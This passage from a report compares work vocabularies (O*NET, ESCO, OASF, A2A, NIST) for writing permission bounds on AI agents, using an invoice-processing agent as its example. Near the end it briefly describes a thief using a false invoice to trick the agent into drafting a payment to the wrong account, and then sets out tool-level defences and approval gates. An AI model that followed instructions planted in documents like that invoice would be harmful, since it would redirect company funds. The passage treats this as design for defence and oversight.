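Models also disagree when they have far fewer options to choose from. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, a working paper from George Washington University, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) had three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rate O\*NET's tasks on three five-level scales. The scales measure how much judgement a task needs, how hard it would be for a machine to do physically, and how far rules or customs restrict the use of AI for it. The models rated 23,850 pairs, each consisting of a task statement and one of its detailed work activities (DWAs).

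This study tests ratings, not the choice of a code. O\*NET's analysts had already linked every task to its activities, and the models only had to rate each pair from 0 to 4. Someone coding an agent's work has to choose among 2,087 DWAs and decide how many apply, so two people have many more ways to disagree.

The models first rated each pair separately, using the same 5,200 words of instructions. Whenever they did not all agree, they rated the pair again after reading one another's reasoning, and the majority rating became final. On the judgement scale, 9,064 pairs (38%) went to this second round. Afterwards, 1.5% of all pairs still lacked a majority on at least one scale.

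Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also ran the whole procedure three times on 420 tasks to see whether it would give the same answers.

| Scale | Agreement between runs, first round | Agreement between runs, after the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement needed | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| Physical difficulty | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| Rules and customs | 71.1% | 98.3% |
| All three | 75.0% | 90.8% |

Exchanging reasons clearly made the results more stable, but it is less clear why, because the paper describes the second round inconsistently. In one description the models see each other's ratings and reasoning, and in the other they see only the reasoning. If they saw the ratings, some of the improvement may come from models changing their ratings to match the majority.

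The scale for rules and customs was the most stable, but it did poorly in one comparison with outside records. Ten occupations, including urban planners and hydrologists, had professional certification but no state licence. The models found a professional restriction on at least one task in only four of them. Ten occupations are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but the result shows why a company shouldn't treat agreement between models as proof that a code is right.

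### Five codes at 90% agreement

An agent's job usually needs more than one code. The invoice agent might need five, for searching files, checking amounts, updating the ledger, preparing payments and writing to suppliers. If two readers agree on each code 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on all five with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Two people would differ on at least one code in about 41% of jobs. To agree on every code in 90% of jobs, they would need to agree on each code about 98% of the time.

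Errors may not be independent. A vague description could confuse the readers about every code, which would concentrate the disagreements in fewer jobs. With 90% agreement on each code, agreement on all five could range from 50%, if errors never occurred together, to 90%, if they always did. Adding the auditor as a third reader can't raise the figure, because all three agree only when the first two do.

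If two readers choose different codes and the bound permits both, their disagreement doesn't change what the agent may do. But under the "all" rule, which requires permission for every code, disagreement over a single code can lead one reader to allow a job that the other refuses.

### Why errors do not average out in a permission

Suppose a supervisor counts 1,000 agents, of which 500 check invoices and 500 post entries to ledgers. The coders give 50 agents of each kind the other kind's code. The totals are still 500 and 500, so the supervisor's statistics are correct even though 100 agents have the wrong code. If those codes set permissions, the mistakes don't cancel out, because 50 agents that should only check invoices are allowed to change ledgers and 50 that should post entries can't.

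The same effect helps explain why Anthropic's two methods agreed so well about broad categories. When a method assigns a conversation to the wrong one of two similar tasks, the error often disappears once the researchers add up all the tasks in a category. Handa and colleagues can also divide a conversation equally between occupations that share a task, but a company has to either permit an agent's payment or refuse it.

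Random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel as a statistician collects more data, but a company that adds agents only gets more wrong permissions. At an error rate of 2%, a company with 1,000 bounds, each stated as a single code, should expect about 20 wrong ones, and a thief may need only one of them. The errors may not be random either, since an operator who wants a job done has a reason to prefer the code that allows it.

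### Definitions, contrast notes and examples

A company could begin by writing the definitions that O\*NET's DWAs lack. A contrast note, which explains how a code differs from similar ones, would help with the codes readers are most likely to confuse. The table shows what a company might write for "Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data".

| Entry | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | Comparing financial records with each other without changing any of them |
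| Contrast note | If the agent also corrects a record, add "Maintain financial or account records". If it sends money, add "Execute sales or other financial transactions". |
| Example that fits | Matching an invoice to a purchase order |
| Example that needs another code | Comparing a supplier's statement with the ledger and correcting the differences |
| When no code fits | Leave the work uncoded and ask the author of the bound |

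With this note, the three readers at the start of the section would probably all give the supplier statement job two codes and see that a bound permitting only verification does not allow the job.

The notes should also supply the context that a human worker's occupation would provide. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga repeat an example from earlier research in which "Execute sales or other financial transactions" means handling cash for a gambling cage worker but e-mailing order confirmations for an online merchant. The invoice agent's bound excludes this activity, so a reader who thinks of the merchant might stop the agent from confirming an order by e-mail, while one who thinks of the cage worker would not.

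Good notes will not remove every disagreement. The models in the rating study had definitions, worked examples and a test question for each boundary, but their ratings still differed on more than a third of the pairs on the judgement scale. Nearly half of those differences were between following a procedure and using some judgement, which made little difference to the study's main estimate because it counts both levels as work AI can do. A company can therefore reserve its most careful notes for places where a permitted code borders on one it has not permitted. This would also save a lot of writing, because the study's instructions come to about 350 words for each of the 15 levels, and notes of that length for every DWA would run to more than 700,000 words.

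Before relying on its notes, a company could have two people separately code descriptions of jobs that its agents might do. The two would then compare their reasons, as the models did, and add the disputed cases and their decisions to the notes as examples, because an outside auditor will not have heard the discussion. New people should then code a fresh set of jobs, since the first two would agree on the old ones by remembering the answers.

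Language models could make this testing cheaper. The three models rated all 23,850 pairs for under $100, so a company could afford to have several models code each new job and send any disagreement to a person. It should not rely on the models' own confidence ratings, which Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga collected but did not use because one provider's models reported high confidence almost regardless of how hard the task was.

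## Do vocabularies built for AI agents do better?

Several vocabularies designed for software might supply better terms for a deployment bound than O\*NET, ESCO and ISCO, which describe people's work. However, they were made for finding agents, testing them or studying how people use AI, and none was made for writing permissions.

### The Open Agentic Schema Framework

AGNTCY, a project that builds open infrastructure for AI agents, maintains the Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF). An OASF record is a structured file that describes one agent. Publishers label a record with skills and domains so that other people and programs can find the agent, as AGNTCY's *Open Agentic Schema Framework* explains.

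*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) defines skills as "active competencies an agent can perform", such as summarising text. Skills have a separate tree from domains, which are settings such as healthcare or retail finance. With 100 skills and 50 domains, the two trees need 150 entries, whereas a list of every combination would need 5,000. To find an agent that summarises medical text, the directory looks up the agents with that skill and the agents in that domain, and keeps those on both lists. O\*NET's task statements, by contrast, tie each activity to an occupation.

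Each entry has a number that shows its place in the tree. In AGNTCY's *Taxonomy of AI Agent Skills*, an early edition of the list, natural language generation is 102 and text summarisation, below it, is 10202. But the skill and domain trees reuse the same numbers. For example, 10702 is the skill "Problem Solving" in that edition and the domain *data security* in an example from *Understanding AGNTCY*, an engineer's blog post. A bound would therefore have to cite the tree and the edition as well as the number.

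OASF handles change better than O\*NET in some ways. Every record states its schema version, and the project may hold back changes that would break existing records until the next major version, according to AGNTCY's *OASF Contribution Guide*. API Evangelist's *OASF Schema API* lists four schema versions that the project's server still offers, from 0.7.0 to 1.1.0. Muscariello and colleagues' design also gives each skill its own version number, whose first part changes only when the new meaning is incompatible with the old one. A program could then distinguish a harmless rewording from a change in the permitted work, which it can't do with O\*NET. But AGNTCY's sample record gives a version only for the schema as a whole.

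The directory checks each record before accepting it and rejects any skill or domain that the schema does not define, according to AGNTCY's *Records and Validation*. Since version 1.0.0, released in February 2026, the check also detects when a publisher enters the same skill twice, once by number and once by name (AGNTCY, *Releases*). These checks prevent invented terms, but they don't show whether the agent has the skill.

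A company can add its own terms in a private extension and still use the validation software, but fewer directories will be able to read its records. For example, if a bank added a skill called "match supplier invoices", its directory could still pull records from the official network, but only directories with the same extension could pull the bank's records. If the bank changed existing terms, it could exchange records only with directories that had made the same changes.

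### An e-mail agent with no code for sending e-mail

AGNTCY's documentation includes a sample record for an agent that "can send and receive emails". The record lists three skills.

| Code | Skill | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 10306 | Search | Information retrieval and synthesis |
| 10202 | Summarisation | Natural language generation |
| 60103 | Document retrieval | Retrieval of information |

None of these skills involves sending an e-mail, which is the most consequential thing the agent does. The same three codes would suit an agent that searches a library catalogue. The record has no domain either, so the codes don't distinguish an agent that answers customers' complaints from one that sorts a chief executive's mail. E-mail appears only in the publisher's free-text fields, such as the agent's name and description.

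This is only an example, and a careful publisher could add more codes. But most of the skills in the early list are technical functions of language software. The invoice agent would probably need "Fact Extraction" to read an invoice and "Fact and Claim Verification" to compare it with an order, and both would apply equally well to an agent that checks newspaper articles. Some newer skills, such as compliance assessment, come closer to describing work.

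Familiar terms can also have unexpected meanings. In the early OASF list, "Content Moderation" means that the agent avoids producing harmful content itself, so the term doesn't fill the gap in O\*NET for agents that remove abusive posts.

In one proposal, OASF contributors argued that the fixed list of skills can't capture finer differences between agents, while a free-text description leaves the publisher too much freedom. They suggested listing sample requests that an agent can handle, such as blocking two departments from using social media, so that search software could match a user's request to them. This would probably help people find a suitable agent, but a few sample requests do not show where the agent's permission ends.

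### Free text on an agent card

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026, sets rules for how one agent asks another to do something. Each agent publishes a card that describes it and lists its skills. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, requires every skill to have an identifier, a name, a description and keyword tags. The publisher may also add example requests.

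The publisher writes all of these freely. One company might call a skill "invoice-check" and another might call the same skill "ap-review", and a program comparing the identifiers would not match them. Cards therefore have the same problem as bounds in free text, but they let a publisher describe any kind of work, including new kinds. By contrast, Muscariello and colleagues chose not to index free-form tags in AGNTCY's directory, partly to keep searches predictable.

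### Ability is not permission

OASF and A2A skills, like ESCO skills, describe what an agent can do, not what a company allows it to do. Google Cloud calls A2A skills "largely a descriptive concept" and describes them as behaviours the agent is likely to succeed at.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that a skill appears only on the card, not in a request. The calling agent sends a message, and the receiving agent infers from it which skill the caller wants. A card can state which access rights a caller needs for each skill, so the receiving agent can refuse some callers. This controls who may ask for the work, but not what the receiving agent may do while carrying it out.

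A2A lets an agent pause during a task to ask for authorisation. If another agent gave it the task, that agent can pause too and pass the request on until it reaches a person. But the protocol deliberately leaves others to define what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how someone can revoke it.

AGNTCY's own permission system does not use OASF skills. Administrators instead list tools by name, such as "gmail_find_email", and choose whether to allow each one, deny it, or require a person's approval. Software can check the rule whenever the agent calls a tool because the call includes the tool's name. By contrast, AGNTCY describes a user's objective for an agent as free-form prose, and "nothing downstream can check a call against it". AGNTCY develops a skill vocabulary but still uses tool names for permissions, which is good evidence that skill codes alone are not enough to block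 actions.

### Eighteen activities drawn from O\*NET

In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) consider labels such as "retrieval" and "summarisation" too narrow to describe work, and occupations too broad. Their inventory of 18 work activities is meant to be broader than those labels but narrower than occupations. They designed it to let people who report benchmark results state what kind of work a score is evidence about.

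They built the inventory in five steps:

1. They took O\*NET 30.2's task statements for knowledge work in occupations that need at least a medium level of preparation. With help from GPT-5.5, they removed manual, performative and routine clerical tasks, which left 12,464 statements.
2. A stricter screen kept 8,372 of these, which they rewrote without the vocabulary of any profession.
3. Software sorted the rewritten statements into 108 groups with similar meanings.
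4. A language model summarised the groups and a panel of experts reviewed the results. The panel rejected lists of 38, 39 and 16 activities before accepting 18 in the fourth round.
5. They applied the 18 labels to all 12,464 statements.

| Activity | Statements | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1,732 | Drawing a supported conclusion from evidence |
| Administration | 1,517 | Planning or maintaining an organisation's resources and processes |
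| Design | 992 | Specifying a system, plan or product |
| Inspection | 963 | Checking something against rules or standards |
| Troubleshooting | 902 | Diagnosing a problem and fixing it or recommending a fix |
| Record-keeping | 882 | Creating, changing, storing or finding official records |
| Teaching | 814 | Helping someone learn |
| Procedure-execution | 735 | Following a prescribed procedure |
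| Representation | 615 | Speaking or acting for a client or organisation |
| Coordination | 603 | Aligning people, timing and dependencies |
| Creative-production | 543 | Making original media or text to a brief |
| Fabrication | 505 | Making, installing or maintaining physical things |
| Appraisal | 453 | Grading, valuing or judging something |
| Advising | 403 | Tailoring a recommendation to a person or case |
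| Investigation | 377 | Reconstructing an event or pattern |
| Emergency-response | 212 | Stabilising an urgent incident |
| Self-study | 186 | Keeping one's own skills up to date |
| Rule-enforcement | 30 | Upholding rules of behaviour or procedure |

The average activity covers about 692 statements. O\*NET's general work activities have about 587 links to statements each, so the new labels are roughly as broad as O\*NET's top level. The invoice agent would need at least the inspection activity to match invoices and the record-keeping activity to post ledger entries. But record-keeping also includes changing a supplier's bank details. It also covers both finding and altering records, so an author could not use it to give the agent read-only access.

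The inventory's best feature for someone writing a bound is its contrast notes, which O\*NET's detailed work activities (DWAs) lack. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* distinguishes, for example, inspection (checking something against rules) from appraisal (assigning a judgement or value) and troubleshooting (diagnosing a problem and dealing with it). With these notes, two readers could probably agree that comparing an invoice with an order is inspection.

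Hua and colleagues also tested whether ESCO skills fit into the activities. They selected 5,826 skills that are essential to at least one occupation among managers, professionals and technicians. A language model assigned each skill to one of the 18 activities or to "none of the above". It assigned 5,730 (98.3%) to an activity, and most of the other 96 were personal traits, subject knowledge, perceptual abilities or language proficiency.

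The 98.3% figure may mainly reflect how broad the categories are, as with the placement rates for agent benchmarks. Only 66.8% of the model's answers were high-confidence. The mix of work also differs between the two sources. Advising accounts for 3.2% of the O\*NET statements and 8.9% of the ESCO skills, while troubleshooting accounts for 7.2% and 2.1%. The inventory might have looked different if Hua and colleagues had started from ESCO.

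The first screening step matters more for the invoice agent because much of its work is routine and clerical. The ESCO test also excluded skills that are essential only to clerks. The labels "inspection" and "record-keeping" still seem to fit, but the process that produced them probably left out many of the tasks that companies are most willing to give to software.

Hua and colleagues describe the inventory as a starting point that others can revise or replace, and warn against treating it as a final classification of knowledge work. They want future work to compare the activities with job advertisements, professional standards and records of how people work.

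### NIST's human–AI activities

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a similar list two years earlier. *AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024) lists 16 activities through which an AI system can contribute to a person's goal, including content creation, detection, monitoring, prediction, recommendation and decision making. The activities do not depend on the kind of AI or the field, so monitoring could mean watching for wildfires or for faults in a factory. A task may combine several activities. The list is based on common uses in industry and was checked against AI projects at NIST and other federal agencies.

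Each activity is defined, but too broadly to limit what an agent may do. "Digital assistance" includes carrying out the tasks a user requests in conversation, so permission for it would let an agent do nearly anything a user asked. "Performance improvement" means improving the quality and efficiency of an outcome, which is a purpose rather than an action. "Process automation" would probably cover the invoice agent's work, but also paying the invoices.

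NIST intended the list for measuring and evaluating AI systems and planned to update it. NIST's *Human-Centered SI*, last updated in October 2026, still describes the original 16 activities and mentions no revised edition, although the team continues to work on making the list more useful. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", because of an executive order from September 2026.)

### How the vocabularies compare

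The table applies the seven tests for a vocabulary of agent tasks.

| Vocabulary | Stable identifiers | Clear definitions | Hierarchy | Coverage | Consistent coding | Managed change | Checkable terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O\*NET DWAs | Codes, which changed format in 2026 | Labels and example tasks | Strict tree | Wide, but little new digital work | Doubtful for narrow codes | Quarterly releases with an archive | Few |
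| ESCO skills | Permanent web addresses | Descriptions, some scope notes | Yes, but grouped by mixed features | Wide, but slow to add new work | Unknown | Numbered versions with lists of changes | Some |
| ISCO unit groups | Four-digit codes | Definitions and typical tasks | Strict tree of jobs | Whole jobs only | Better for broad groups | About 20 years between editions | None |
| OASF skills | Numbers, reused in the domain tree | Short definitions | Yes | Mostly technical functions | Unknown | Numbered versions, with old ones in service | Some |
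| A2A skills | Chosen by each publisher | Each publisher's own | None | Anything a publisher describes | No shared codes | Left to each publisher | Depends on the wording |
| Hua and colleagues' activities | Names only | Definitions and contrast notes | 18 activities above 108 groups | Knowledge work, without routine clerical tasks | Unknown | No schedule | Few |
| NIST's activities | Names only | Short definitions | None | Very broad uses of AI | Unknown | No new edition since 2024 | Few |

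Of the agent vocabularies, OASF has the best identifiers and the best process for managing changes, and it benefits in both from the habits of software developers. O\*NET and ESCO are still better at naming the work itself. Epoch AI's task list for AI research suggests that a vocabulary can be both modern and detailed, but the list covers only one field.

The terms in all seven vocabularies are hard to check. A log may show that an agent called a search tool, which is enough to recognise OASF's "Search", but it rarely shows whether the agent was searching to verify an invoice or to satisfy someone's curiosity about a colleague's pay. Switching to another list of terms would not solve this, so a bound that has to block actions also needs conditions and tool permissions.

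### The invoice agent's bound as a combined record

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which followed a January 2025 workshop with about 140 experts, offers useful terms for tool permissions. It sorts tools by level of access (read-only, limited write or unrestricted write) and by whether they operate in a trusted environment. For example, an agent that uses one company application through its normal interface has limited write access in a trusted environment, while an agent that controls a whole internet-connected computer has unrestricted write access in an untrusted one.

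Hua and colleagues' advice on describing a benchmark's setting helps with the conditions. They ask for the materials a system receives, its tools, its role and scope, and the state of the work before and after. Role and scope include what the system may decide, what it must leave to others and when it should refer a question to someone else.

The table combines these ideas with O\*NET codes from the original invoice example. The tool names are made up.

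| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational codes (O\*NET 31.0) | Permitted work | Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data (4.A.2.a.2.a.9); Maintain financial or account records (4.A.3.b.6.j.3); Prepare cash for deposit or disbursement (4.A.2.a.2.d.3) |
| | Excluded work | Execute financial transactions (4.A.4.c.1.c); Authorize business activities or transactions (4.A.2.b.1.c) |
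| Conditions | Materials | Suppliers' invoices, and orders from the company's own system |
| | Role and scope | An employee releases every payment; the agent never changes bank details; it refers mismatched invoices to accounts staff |
| | Finished state | A new ledger entry and a draft payment to the account in the supplier file |
| Tool permissions | Read only | read_invoice, find_order, read_supplier |
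| | Limited write | add_ledger_entry, draft_payment |
| | Needs approval | reverse_ledger_entry |
| | Denied | release_payment, change_supplier and any tool not listed |

The codes show people what the agent is for and let a supervisor compare it with agents at other banks. Tool names don't help with this comparison, because the same tool may be called "draft_payment" at one bank and "create_transfer" at another. The codes also help an employee decide whether a new job is suitable for the agent, using the "all" rule and the company's notes on what each code means.

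The conditions add distinctions that are missing from the codes. The condition on bank details settles whether changing them counts as maintaining financial records, and denying the tool stops the agent even if it misunderstands the condition.

Engineers have to build some conditions into the tools themselves. Suppose "draft_payment" lets the agent type in an account number. A thief could use a false invoice to trick the agent into putting the wrong account in the draft, without touching the supplier file, and a hurried employee might release the payment. A rule that only allows or denies tools by name could not prevent this, so the tool should take the account number from the supplier file and give the agent no way to enter another.

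In AGNTCY's system, a request for approval pauses the tool call and sends a notification to a person's device. The notification shows which agent is calling, what it is calling and the tool. Someone asked to approve the reversal of a ledger entry would also need to see the entry, the amount and the agent's reason.

An action should go ahead only if all three parts allow it. A wrong code might then stop useful work, but it could never give the agent a tool that the company had denied. Likewise, access to the ledger tool does not entitle the agent to work on payroll records. Software can enforce the tool permissions at every call, but a person or a model usually has to judge whether a job fits the codes. That judgment is less reliable, so the company should not depend on it to prevent theft.

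Before the invoice agent asks a purchasing agent for help, a program can compare the codes in their bounds. But the request has no standard field for the work requested, so the purchasing agent can't check the request against a code when it arrives. AGNTCY proposes an extension to A2A in which the caller would declare the skill, actions and resources it intends to use. The declaration could only narrow what the caller was already allowed to do, and the receiving agent would still have to enforce its own limits. A company could add O\*NET codes to such a declaration, but nobody has registered the extension. Until someone does, each agent's tool permissions have to be strict enough to work without the declaration.
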